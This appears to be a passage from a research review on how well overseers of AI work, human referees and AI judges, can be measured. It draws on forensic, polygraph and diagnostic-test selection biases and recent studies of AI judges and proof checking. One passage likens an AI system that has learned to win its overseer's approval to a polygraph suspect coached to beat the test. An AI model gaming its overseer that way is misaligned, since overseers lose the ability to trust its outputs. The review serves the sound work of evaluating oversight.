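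The Houston examiners never matched a print to the wrong person, but they made other kinds of error, and their accuracy varied with the quality of the print. Some of the difficulty arose before the examiners compared any prints. When the person who left a print was in the fingerprint database, only 41.7% of searches listed that person as a candidate.

The absence of false matches is good news, since a false match could help convict an innocent person. It is also evidence against the claim that harder tests always reveal more of the most dangerous mistakes. But even if examiners could have made a false match on every one of the 376 prints, finding none would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. The Houston tests were also blind as well as harder, so we can't attribute the whole difference from the commercial test to difficulty.

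Blind testing works only if examiners can't tell mock cases from real ones. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* reports on the firearms section of Houston's crime laboratory, where examiners decide whether a particular gun fired a bullet or cartridge. The laboratory offered a gift card to anyone who identified a mock case and charged a dollar for a wrong guess. Three of the 11 examiners identified some, one of them because the gun smelled too old. The laboratory's head, Peter Stout, says its staff have struggled to make test bullets look as though they had gone through a person and hit a wall.

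A 2025 analysis by the psychologist Nicholas Scurich, Stout and others found that examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they knew an item was a test. The sample is very small, other researchers dispute the finding, and the journal has opened an investigation into the paper.

An examiner who may answer "inconclusive" can use that answer to remove hard items from a test, even when the tester chose them well. Suppose an examiner judges 100 items, gets 49 right and one wrong, and answers "inconclusive" on the other 50. The error rate is 1% if the tester counts inconclusive answers as correct, 2% if the tester drops those items, and 51% if the tester counts them as wrong. An AI judge that may answer "unsure" could remove hard items in the same way.

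### Which patients get the definitive test?

Medical researchers evaluate a diagnostic test by comparing it with a reference standard, the best available way to find out whether a patient has the disease. They usually report the test's sensitivity, which is the share of patients with the disease whom the test flags, and its specificity, which is the share of patients without the disease whom the test clears. If we think of a wrong output as a patient with the disease, an overseer's false acceptance rate is one minus its sensitivity, and its false rejection rate is one minus its specificity.

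Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe two ways the choice of patients can distort these figures. Spectrum bias occurs when a test performs differently in different groups of patients and a study covers only some of them. Researchers often compare severely ill patients with completely healthy volunteers, which makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. Verification bias occurs when only some patients get the reference standard, or when different patients get different ones.

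Leaving out hard cases may have inflated the accuracy reported in some studies of ultrasound for blood clots in the leg. When researchers enrolled every eligible patient in turn, emergency doctors using ultrasound had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. Studies that did not enrol patients this way reported a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 92% to 100%. Pavlou and colleagues suggest that those studies may have excluded complex cases, patients who were difficult to scan, or ambiguous results.

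The wider evidence is less consistent. Pavlou and colleagues cite two reviews that used the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds that a test flags a sick patient divided by the odds that it flags a healthy one. In a review of 184 studies, this ratio was about three times as high when researchers had recruited sick and healthy people separately. The same review found no inflation from failing to enrol patients consecutively, but the other found inflation of around 50%.

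Verification bias can push sensitivity and specificity in opposite directions. Suppose 100 patients have a disease and 100 do not, and a test correctly classifies 70 patients in each group. Doctors then order the reference standard for everyone the test flagged, but for only a tenth of those it cleared.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the test | 70 | 30 |
| Cleared by the test | 30 | 70 |
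| Flagged and verified | 70 | 30 |
| Cleared and verified | 3 | 7 |

Among the verified patients, sensitivity is 70/73, or 96%, and specificity is 7/37, or 19%. The true value of both is 70%. The study has lost most of the patients the test cleared. Losing the sick ones raises the measured sensitivity, and losing the healthy ones lowers the measured specificity. The same bias would make an overseer's false acceptances look rarer than they are and its false rejections more common.

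Heart scans provide a real example of similar size. Doctors are more likely to order an angiogram, the reference standard for coronary artery disease, after an abnormal scan. One set of scans had a measured sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 13%. After a statistical correction, the estimated sensitivity fell to 65% and the estimated specificity rose to 67%.

The correction, which Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published in 1983, applies the disease rate among verified patients to unverified patients with the same test result. In the invented example, three of the ten verified patients whom the test cleared had the disease, so the correction gives an estimate of 30 among all 100 cleared patients, which is right. It works because the doctors in the example paid no attention to how ill those patients looked. The corrected figures for the heart scans depend on a similar assumption.

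### When the verified cases are the harder ones

Doctors often pay attention to how ill a patient looks. In a large study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans, but only 57 of them received an angiogram. Pavlou and colleagues give percentages that imply five of those 57 had a clot, so the scan was right about the other 52, or 91%.

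The researchers followed the other 74 patients for a year and found no sign of a clot in any of them. If none of the 74 had a clot, the scan was right about 126 of 131 patients, or 96%. The researchers concluded that the true figure was between 91% and 96%, probably closer to 96%. Without the follow-up, they could have concluded only that it was between 40% and 96%.

In this study, a clear scan looked less trustworthy among the verified patients than it probably was, perhaps because doctors ordered angiograms for the patients who still worried them. Leaving out the other 74 lowers the measured specificity, because it removes patients whom the scan had correctly cleared. It would also raise the measured sensitivity if any of the 74 had a clot that the follow-up missed.

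The same possibility arises for AI systems that diagnose thyroid nodules, which are lumps in the thyroid gland and are mostly harmless. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, explain that researchers can usually confirm a diagnosis only after surgeons have removed the nodule. Surgeons leave most low-risk nodules in place, so the confirmed cases may include an unusually large share of difficult or malignant ones. An AI system could then be more accurate on everyday nodules than on the ones in its test.

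Li and Wang do not measure this effect, and it doesn't necessarily apply to every figure. Some malignant nodules are easy to identify, and if many of the removed nodules are obvious cancers, the system's sensitivity could still look too high.

The example weakens the first premise of the argument about overseers, that testers know the answers mainly where checking is easy. People also work to establish the truth when they are in doubt and the stakes are high. A developer who asks experts to settle only the outputs that two overseers disagree about will likewise collect unusually hard items, and the resulting score may understate both overseers' accuracy on ordinary work.

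### What carries over to overseers of AI?

The polygraph problem can arise whenever an overseer's verdict determines which outputs somebody investigates, as when a developer checked only the answers that Overseer A rejected. Here *r* is how many times more likely the developer is to discover that an output is wrong if the overseer rejected it, and its value depends on the kind of work. For example, users may quickly notice a fault in an app, but a subtle mistake in a research report might never be discovered.

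The psychologist David Lykken once proposed that the FBI give polygraph tests as usual, take no action on the results, and let a panel establish the truth later. Krapohl and colleagues thought this impractical, because the FBI would not ignore one of its tools while it had serious crimes to solve. AI developers don't have this problem, because they can run an AI judge on past outputs without acting on its verdicts. They can also repeat the test as often as they like. But they still need a way to find out, independently of the judge, which outputs were wrong.

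Fingerprint laboratories also have software that can grade a print before anyone examines it. The grade is related to examiners' accuracy, so a test maker can choose prints that are about as poor as those in real cases. There is no comparably simple way to grade how hard a safety argument or a long proof will be to check. Inserting blind test items into routine work is easier to copy in AI oversight, although an AI judge might spot artificial items, as some of the Houston examiners did.

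Medical researchers can often check a test against a much better reference standard. For frontier items, the best available reference may be experts who share the overseer's blind spots. Pavlou and colleagues note that sensitivity and specificity both come out too high when the test and the reference err on the same patients, and too low when their errors are independent. An imperfect answer key can therefore bias an overseer's score in either direction, and adjusting for which cases were verified will not remove that bias.

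Polygraphs also differ from medical scans in that suspects can learn to beat them. Iacono cites experiments in which at least half of the guilty volunteers passed after less than 30 minutes of instruction in tricks such as biting their tongues or doing mental arithmetic during the comparison questions. The laboratory results behind the National Research Council's median of 0.86 come from people without this training. An AI system that has learned to win an overseer's approval may be more like a coached suspect than a patient. If so, an overseer's score on outputs from before that learning could be too high, even if the tester drew those outputs at random and established the truth about every one.

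## Do overseers of AI err more as the items get harder?

The argument's second premise is that overseers err mainly where checking is hard. In 2025 and 2026, several teams tested AI judges on problems of varying difficulty, and their results only partly support it. AI judges make more mistakes on harder problems, but not always the dangerous kind, and sometimes difficulty matters less than which model wrote the answer.

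### Harder problems and stricter judges

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and 14 open language models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters. Each model attempted 4,444 problems in mathematics, college-level knowledge and verbal reasoning, 64 times per problem. Each then judged a sample of answers from all 15 models, writing out its reasoning and ruling each answer correct or incorrect without seeing the answer key. The team rated a problem's difficulty by how rarely the models solved it, and divided the problems into four equal bands.

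As the problems got harder, the judges rejected a steadily larger share of the right answers, but there was no consistent trend in how many wrong answers they caught.

The likely reason is that a judge often solves the problem itself and compares its answer with the one it is marking. On a hard problem its own answer is often wrong, so it rejects a right answer that differs. Zhou and colleagues found mistakes of this kind in 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections on hard problems. A judge with a wrong answer will still reject a different wrong answer, which may be why its ability to catch errors suffers less.

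This habit can fail badly when a question has few possible answers. Suppose there are three options and the judge always picks one of the two wrong ones. It will reject every right answer and pass about half of the wrong ones, which is worse than chance. Zhou and colleagues use this to explain why their judges did worse than chance on some hard verbal reasoning problems.

On average, these judges' false acceptance rates on the easiest problems were a fair estimate of their rates on the hardest. This main result contradicts the simple version of the argument, that an overseer who does well on easy items lets more bad work through on hard ones. Testing only on easy problems would mainly have hidden how much stricter the judges become on hard ones, which is usually less dangerous than accepting more bad work.

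Even if a judge's false acceptance rate stays constant, the answers it passes are more likely to be wrong on hard problems, because models get more of those problems wrong. Suppose a judge passes 30% of wrong answers at every level of difficulty, 95% of right answers to easy problems and 70% of right answers to hard ones. If a model gets 90 of 100 easy problems right, the judge will pass about 85 right answers and three wrong ones. If the model gets only 40 of 100 hard problems right, the judge will pass 28 right answers and 18 wrong ones. The share of wrong answers among those it passes rises from about 3% to 39%.

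Zhou and colleagues also tested two reasoning models, versions of Qwen3 that work through a problem at length before giving a verdict. Both caught fewer wrong answers on harder problems in all three subjects, as expected from the simple argument. Leading AI models now work this way, so these two may be a better guide to current judges than the other 15. But two models from one family are weak evidence.

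The study also covers only problems with known short answers. Even its hardest band, which contains problems that models rarely solve, therefore provides no direct evidence about items whose answers can't be checked. The answer key records only final answers, so a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning counts as right. When a judge notices the fault and rejects the solution, the study counts this as a false rejection. If this happens more often on hard problems, the trend in false rejections will look steeper than it is.

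### Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to see

Error detection depended more on which model wrote the answer than on how hard the problem was. In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues made this comparison on problems that every model got wrong at least once, so harder problems cannot explain the difference.

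They think the difference comes from the kinds of mistakes the models make. Weak models contradict themselves, make arithmetic errors or never reach an answer, and a judge can spot these faults without understanding the problem well. A strong model is more likely to overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there. The team used another AI model to examine almost 99,000 wrong answers and found fewer surface-level errors in stronger models' answers.

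Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found that similarity between the judge and the writer also matters. In their study of 37 models and nine tasks, judges were more likely to pass wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family. They were also more lenient towards models whose solutions resembled their own. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 come from the same developer, so similarity may explain some of the drop from 68% to 17%. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because nearly all of Zhou and colleagues' judges caught fewer errors from stronger models.

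These findings point to a selection effect that doesn't depend on which problems the tester chooses. A developer may build a known-answer test from one model's outputs and keep using it for years. Each new model then makes subtler mistakes than the ones in the test, so the overseer's score increasingly overstates their accuracy. This is fairly easy to fix for problems with stored answers, because the tester can have the newest model attempt them and mark its answers automatically.

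### Some hard problems are cheap to check

Lu and colleagues also compared whole tasks and found that judges were more accurate on tasks that models solved more often. The correlation was strong, but it supports the second premise less than it seems to, because some of it is arithmetic. A judge that passed every answer would be right exactly as often as the models it was judging, so its accuracy would correlate perfectly with theirs.

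The study's second measure, verifier gain, avoids this problem. It is the share of right answers among those the judge passes, minus the share among all answers, so a judge that passes everything has a gain of zero on every task. When the judge and the solver were different models, verifier gain was also higher on the easier tasks, which means the judges were more useful there. When models marked their own work, verifier gain had essentially no correlation with how easy the task was.

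On four of the nine tasks, the judges did better than the difficulty of the problems would suggest. Two were sets of competition and school mathematics problems, and the others were sudoku and 3SAT. A 3SAT puzzle is a long list of conditions, each involving three on-off switches, and the solver must find a setting of the switches that meets every condition. Solving a 3SAT puzzle or a sudoku can take a very long time, but checking a solution only requires going through the conditions one by one. Answers to questions about science or general knowledge can't be checked this way, because a judge that doesn't know a fact has little to compare the answer with.

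So far, difficulty has meant how hard a problem is to solve. *Self-Guided LLM Reasoning for Error Diagnosis in Vehicle Routing Problems* (2026) comes closer to varying how hard an answer is to check. The researchers planted mistakes in delivery route plans and asked language models to find them. The models reliably noticed when a plan overloaded a vehicle, but they almost never noticed when a plan missed a time window or exceeded a distance limit.

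A checker can find an overloaded vehicle with a single sum, but may have to work out the arrival time at every earlier stop to find a late delivery. That is probably why detection fell so sharply, and it is the clearest support here for the second premise. However, a short program could catch all of these mistakes, so they were hard only for a judge that had to check them by reading.

Other judges also appear to be less accurate overall on harder items. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on the judges that developers use in training, reports that general-purpose language models lose about 20 percentage points of accuracy on hard items, compared with 8 for the best systems. These figures don't show how many of the extra errors were false acceptances.

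### Is a proof easier to check than to write?

Most of these tasks have short answers, which a judge can compare with its own. Proofs are harder to check this way, because two correct proofs may look nothing alike, and one wrong step can invalidate a proof. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to solve 80 recent problems from mathematical olympiads and similar contests, most of which called for proofs. Human experts spent over 500 hours checking the 1,860 steps in the resulting 200 solutions. They marked 780 steps wrong, including those that relied on an earlier mistake.

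Each of the three models then judged its own solutions. On most problems, the model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues are optimistic about this because overseers may not need to be as capable as the systems they check. The result fits Leike's principle that evaluation is generally easier than generation.

The comparison is less encouraging than it looks, because a model that approved all its own steps would be right exactly as often when judging as when solving. A model needs to judge only slightly better than that for its judging accuracy to exceed its solving rate. The result shows that the models caught some of their own mistakes, but it doesn't show that they caught most of them. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) mention in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* that Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal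 standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, yet was only 50% accurate when it graded olympiad proofs.

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 judges. GPT-5 was best at marking individual steps, with an average accuracy of 86.5% across right and wrong steps. The weaker judges failed by passing almost everything. GPT-4.1's scores, for example, imply that it passed about 98% of the right steps and 86% of the wrong ones. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input, and a fairly strong open model passed the step without mentioning the gap.

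Many of these judges scored much higher on ProcessBench, an older test. One specialised judge's score for finding the first mistake in a solution fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on Hard2Verify, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 58.0 to 2.5. A developer who relied on the older test would have badly overestimated both. But Hard2Verify has harder problems, solutions written by stronger models, and far more proofs, so we can't say how much of the fall is due to difficulty alone.

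These judges became too lenient, while those in Zhou and colleagues' study became too strict. One explanation is that a judge reading a proof has no final answer to compare with its own, so it has to find a specific fault to reject a step. A weak judge that can't find one passes the step.

An overseer's form also affects which mistakes it makes. For *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check the work of AI agents. All 19 sets of programs were worse at accepting valid work (21% to 70% accepted) than at rejecting faulty work (79% to 96% rejected). A developer therefore can't assume that an overseer's mistakes on hard items will be false acceptances rather than false rejections, or the reverse.

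Some tests also make judging easier by supplying a correct reference solution. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that cheap judges could match the best ones at passing or failing olympiad proofs when given a reference solution. In an earlier study without reference solutions, cheap judges were about 10% less accurate than the best. Nobody has a reference solution for a frontier item, so a score from a test that supplies one will probably be too high.

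The standard for a frontier item also changes quickly. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena testing platform, compared AI grades for proofs from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad with the final grades after human review, and concluded that the automatic grading was accurate. Grading Olympiad proofs may soon be routine for the best judges, if it isn't already.

### From olympiad proofs to research

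Research mathematics is harder to check, and Barkallah and colleagues tested AI judges on both, using two methods. In the simpler one, a model reads the whole proof and lists the mistakes. In the other, the model first rewrites the proof as self-contained blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and then checks each block separately.

They illustrate the second method with a proof about a set of numbers *S*. An early result shows that *S* can't contain both *d* and −*d*. A later step uses this result as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in *S* have the same sign, which doesn't follow, since *S* could contain 1 and −2. The mistake is easy to miss in a long proof, but it stands out when the early result and the later step are side by side.

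| | Olympiad proofs | Research papers | Refereed research proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 200 AI-written solutions from Hard2Verify | 100 papers with errors their authors later corrected | 16 AI-written proofs that mathematicians had refereed |
| Known mistakes | 780 wrong steps | 109 errors | 24 errors |
| Judge | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5, with high reasoning effort and web search |
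| Runs combined | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| To score, the judge had to | flag the wrong step | name the right place | name the right place and the right reason |
| Share found | about 90% with either method | about 60% with either method | 54% reading directly, 66% with blocks |

The fall from 90% to 60% is the more informative comparison because the judge and the number of runs stayed the same. But the percentages measure different things. In an olympiad proof, one early mistake can make several later steps wrong, so finding 90% of the wrong steps isn't the same as finding 90% of the separate mistakes. The papers are also longer, which may be part of why research is hard to check.

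The figures for the refereed proofs and the papers look similar, but we can't tell from them whether the proofs were harder to check than the papers, because the conditions were different. GPT-5.5 is a stronger model, which should have raised its score, but it had only one run and had to explain each mistake correctly. Combining several runs raised the block method from 66% to 71% and barely helped direct reading.

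The last set is also very small. It has 24 errors, so 54% is about 13 of them and 66% is about 16. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 33% to 74% and 45% to 84%, so both estimates are imprecise.

The share of missed errors is also not a false acceptance rate, because a judge that misses the known error may still flag the paper for something else. On the research papers, the judges flagged several places per paper that matched no known error. Some of these may have been real errors that the authors never disclosed. But an overseer that rejected every paper with a flag would probably reject most of the sound ones too, and one that ignored minor flags would have to decide which were minor. On the refereed proofs, about three-quarters of the flags were correct.

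### OpenAI's First Proof submissions

Human experts can also accept a faulty research proof. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten research problems they had solved but whose solutions they had not yet released. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and posted its attempts on February 14, about when the official solutions came out. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he and his colleagues believed six of the ten attempts had a high chance of being correct.

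Outside mathematicians soon pointed to possible gaps in at least one of the six. On February 20, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) listed five attempts as having a high chance of being correct and several others as still under review. OpenAI had originally thought its proof for problem 2 was likely correct too, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

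The overseer here combined people and AI. OpenAI's researchers consulted outside experts on some of the proofs and used ChatGPT to help verify them, but still misjudged one. They had claimed only a high chance of success, so the error doesn't show that they were overconfident. If each of the six proofs had an 85% chance of being correct, there was a 62% chance that at least one was wrong. The error also doesn't show that experts err more on harder proofs, because there is no comparable record of how the same people did on easier ones.

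Problem 2 already had a solution, and its publication helped bring the mistake to light by giving outside readers something to compare OpenAI's proof with. They also had good reason to read the proof closely, because First Proof had attracted so much attention. A similar mistake in a proof of an open problem might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### Proofs that a machine can check

The main exception to the second premise is a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Every statement in Lean has one exact meaning, and a program confirms that each step follows from the ones before it. This check requires no insight into the proof, so it works equally well however hard the proof was to find or would be for a person to follow.

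In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed in 1999. A 3SAT problem with *n* true-or-false variables can be solved by trying all 2ⁿ settings. The hypothesis states that there is some constant *c* greater than zero such that every algorithm for 3SAT needs time of at least 2ᶜⁿ.

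Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Its exponent grows in proportion to

*n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*).

Dividing by *n* leaves log log *n* / √(log *n*), which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. For any *c*, the exponent eventually falls below *cn*, so the hypothesis is false.

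Few people could have established this by reading the papers. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), OpenAI's first version was so unreadable that a team spent ten days rewriting it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) carries a label stating that humans understand "some parts" of it. But both companies also produced Lean proofs, so a computer could check a result that was a frontier item for human referees.

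A Lean check confirms the theorem as written in the Lean file, but people still have to check that this is the theorem the researchers meant to prove. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) treats a possible mismatch between the two as a more serious concern than bugs in Lean itself. Anthropic writes in the notes on its own proof that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says".

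In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider compared OpenAI's Lean statement with the intended result and found it correct, although its bound is slightly weaker than the one in the paper, with (log log *n*)² in place of log log *n*. The exponent divided by *n* still shrinks towards zero, so the weaker bound is enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis.

The definitions also need checking. Both Lean proofs measured time on a theoretical model of a computer, while the papers used a model closer to an ordinary computer. Novaknown reports that Carlos Toledo, an independent programmer working with Claude, had produced machine checks connecting the two models by early November, although some linking steps were still in ordinary prose. Toledo noted that a person still has to judge whether Lean's definition of the hypothesis matches the textbook one.

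Lean also can't determine what a theorem is useful for. Szeider calculated that the version of OpenAI's algorithm that achieves the paper's main bound tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a puzzle that large. The refutation undermines many theoretical results that assumed the hypothesis, but this algorithm won't solve any real puzzle faster.

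Reading a short formal statement is usually much easier than refereeing a long proof, so Lean reduces the overseer's work without removing it. Getting the proof into Lean can be the harder part. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes a step that is very complicated to express formally, though Fortnow had thought it too obvious to mention in an earlier account of the same proof. Barkallah and colleagues say that translating a piece of research can take experts months or years, even with AI assistance.

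That obstacle is shrinking fast. Fortnow's post asked why OpenAI had released no Lean proof of a particular result, and he later added an update because the company had released one. The larger limit is that somebody must first state the claim formally. Mathematicians can do this for a theorem about 3SAT, but nobody knows how to do it for the claim that an AI system is not scheming.

Lean is also of limited use for testing overseers. A completed proof shows that a theorem is true, but a failed attempt to write one doesn't show that the theorem is false or that the original argument was wrong. A tester who carefully checks that the ordinary and formal versions match could use Lean to collect very hard proofs that an overseer should pass, and so measure its false rejections. To measure false acceptances, the tester needs hard proofs with known mistakes, and finding those mistakes is still mostly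 a job for experts.

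## What is left out when experts write an answer key for hard items?

In June 2026, 30 mathematicians refereed the second batch of First Proof, checking 39 AI-written proofs for mistakes. These proofs are now some of the hardest known-answer items available for testing an overseer. But the organisers could use only problems that somebody had already solved, and the researchers who later turned the referees' reports into an answer key left out more than half of the proofs.

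### How First Proof chose its problems

According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers found some of the AI solutions in the first batch "nearly impossible to vet for correctness". *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter procedure, in which the organisers ran the AI systems themselves, limited each solution to 12 pages and recruited three expert referees for every problem.

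Each problem came from mathematicians who had proved the result in eight pages or fewer but had not made the proof public. Another expert checked each proof. In trials with a 30-minute limit, publicly available models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic solved none of the ten problems that went into the test. The organisers dropped two other candidates because the answers followed quickly from existing work.

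These rules allow problems that are very hard to solve, but they limit how hard the answers are to check. Problem 6 took its authors four or five months, yet the proof had to fit in eight pages. A problem with an 80-page solution, or with no known solution, could not be on the test.

Overseers already face work of that kind. In October 2026, OpenAI released AI-written papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, so about 216 did not. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs. None of these problems could have been in First Proof, because nobody had a solution to compare with the AI's.

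One First Proof problem came close to being open. Problem 3 asks for which probabilities *p* a certain inequality about weighted coin tosses always holds. The people who posed it had proved the inequality only for values of *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and they suspect that proving it for everything up to 1/3 may be as hard as settling an almost 40-year-old conjecture. The referees could still mark the solutions. They passed one that settled some values of *p* correctly and rejected two that claimed the whole range up to 1/3. They found a counterexample to a key step in one of those, and the other relied on results that weren't in the papers it cited. Experts can therefore sometimes see that a proof fails without knowing whether its conclusion is true.

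The choice of AI systems also limited the test. The FAS Current, a Harvard publication, reports that the organisers turned down offers to test companies' most advanced internal models because they wanted systems the public could use. That made the results easier to reproduce, but stronger models tend to make mistakes that are harder to spot, so the referees may have had an easier job than a developer checking its own newest model.

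### How often did the referees disagree?

Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it, and gave it one of four grades:

- Essentially flawless: any remaining complaints are about style.
- Minor revisions: there are a few faults that the writer could readily correct.
- Major revisions: the approach may work, but repairing the proof would take significant effort.
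- Reject: the approach is not clearly salvageable.

Some referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The editors told them to choose "minor" only if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix the problem without anyone reviewing the correction. A correct and comprehensible proof could get no worse than minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations.

The editors then settled on one verdict for each solution. The totals are below, with Momus, a system built at Princeton, shown separately because it did much worse than the others.

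| | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three other systems | 5 | 11 | 3 | 10 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| All 39 solutions | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 |

Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reported that the best system solved six or seven of the ten problems. The uncertainty is presumably about problem 6, which that system left unanswered because of a fault in OpenAI's service. The same fault is why there were 39 solutions instead of 40.

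The referees agreed more than one might expect. The editors' summaries describe an open split over the grade for only two solutions. For a solution to problem 1, both referees accepted the mathematics, but one wanted clearer wording. For a solution to problem 8, they debated whether to reject the proof or ask for major revisions. The proof relied on a supposedly known fact and cited two papers for it, but one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a lot of time on how to prove it, but agreed that a proof would take substantial work. The summaries never describe one referee passing a proof that another failed.

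This is good evidence that experts can agree about research-level proofs, although the conditions were favourable. The referees met in person and could ask one another mathematical questions, though the editors told them to reach their own judgements. They also had reference solutions, since their reports compare the AI solutions with the authors' own. If all 30 referees worked both days of the meeting, they spent about one and a half person-days on each of the 39 proofs.

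Agreement among the referees also doesn't rule out an error they all missed. One system's solution to problem 5 used a theorem as if it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere (any exceptions have zero probability). All three referees rejected the solution, but the editors said a non-expert would find the error subtle. If all three had missed a subtler mistake, they would have agreed that the proof was fine.

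### From 39 proofs to 16

Barkallah and colleagues used these reports to build FirstProofGradingBench, the set of refereed research proofs on which they tested AI judges. On the advice of First Proof's organisers, they discarded every solution from one system, almost certainly Momus, whose proofs each contained many errors. Of the remaining 29 proofs, they kept only those that every referee thought needed major revisions (apparently including outright rejections) and those that every referee called essentially flawless. That left 16 proofs, 13 flawed and three correct.

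Barkallah and colleagues say they kept the proofs on which the referees agreed, but they also dropped proofs that the referees unanimously sent back for minor revisions. Disagreement doesn't seem to have removed any flawed proofs. The editors had rejected 13 of the 29 proofs or asked for major revisions, and 13 is also the number of flawed proofs in the set that was kept. The 13 dropped proofs would then be the 11 with minor revisions and two of the five that the editors called flawless, presumably because at least one referee had given each of those two a lower grade.

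Most of the missing proofs were mathematically sound. The referees complained mainly about poor writing and missing citations. For example, two solutions to problem 2 closely followed a published paper by the problem's author, even using the same labels in the argument, without citing it.

Barkallah and colleagues removed most of the work that an overseer should pass when they left out these proofs. The share of acceptable proofs fell from 16 of 29 (55%) to 3 of 16 (19%). An overseer that rejected everything would be right on 45% of the original 29 proofs but 81% of the remaining 16. An overseer that passed all three correct proofs could still have a false rejection rate of up to about 70%, because three proofs are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

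Barkallah and colleagues avoid part of this problem by scoring individual errors instead of whole proofs. Dropping sound proofs barely changes the share of known errors a judge finds, but it can make false alarms look rarer. When GPT-5.5 read the 16 proofs directly, it found about 13 of the 24 known errors and raised roughly four false alarms. If it had also raised one false alarm on each of the 13 missing proofs, 43% of its complaints (13 of 30) would have been right, down from about three-quarters.

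That extra false alarm per proof is hypothetical but plausible. Under the instructions, the judge must report an error whenever it can't confirm that a cited result applies, and many of the missing proofs had faulty citations.

Discarding Momus's proofs, by contrast, probably made the test harder, because several of its mistakes would have been easy for the judges to catch. In two cases it tried to prove a false statement, and in another the first page contained two inequalities that a simple change of scale shows to be wrong.

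Barkallah and colleagues had good reasons to be selective. With only 24 errors, a few doubtful labels could noticeably change the results. If a proof needed minor revisions, the tester would have to decide whether a skipped step or a missing citation counts as an error, and a judge could lose marks for a reasonable complaint. Proofs full of errors are also hard to label completely, because referees are unlikely to list every mistake once they have decided to reject.

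The same concern applies to the 13 flawed proofs that remain. Barkallah and colleagues treat the 24 errors as the complete list, which lets them count false alarms directly. But a referee who has found a fatal gap has little reason to keep looking, so a judge that found another real mistake could be marked down for it.

First Proof has since made it easier to keep sound but badly written proofs. In its *Third Batch* (2026), referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. The organisers also raised the page limit for human proofs to 12, up from five in the first batch. First Proof (2026) reported in October that the best system had solved nine of the ten problems. The third batch also penalised wrong answers, to encourage systems not to answer when they were likely to be wrong. That is sensible for testing AI mathematicians, but it could remove the doubtful proofs that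 people testing overseers most need.

### Errors that nobody noticed

Barkallah and colleagues' other new test, ArxivMathGradingBench, uses mistakes in real research papers. On arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, authors can upload a corrected version with a short comment. The team searched the comments on mathematics papers from 2023 to 2025 for words such as "error", "mistake" and "fix" next to words such as "lemma" and "theorem". A small AI model then removed comments about typos and presentation, and the researchers checked the remaining entries by hand until they had 100 papers with 109 known errors. The judges read the uncorrected versions.

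Collecting errors from authors' posted corrections is an easy way to find realistic mistakes in work that is hard to check. But an error enters the set only if somebody noticed it and the author posted a correction with a comment identifying where it was. In one paper, the author corrected a lemma after a reader pointed out a miscalculation. In another, the author admitted that a lemma's proof was wrong and that the main result might not be true. If nobody had noticed these errors, both papers would have looked correct.

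Nobody knows how many errors remain unnoticed. In *From Euler to Today*, Rivin (2025) ran an AI system over more than 37,000 mathematics papers. It flagged 2,347 possible errors in 20,666 papers on dynamical systems. Some of these flags are surely false alarms, so they don't provide a reliable error rate. Adding them to an answer key would also create a new selection effect, because the key would then contain the errors that an AI system can find.

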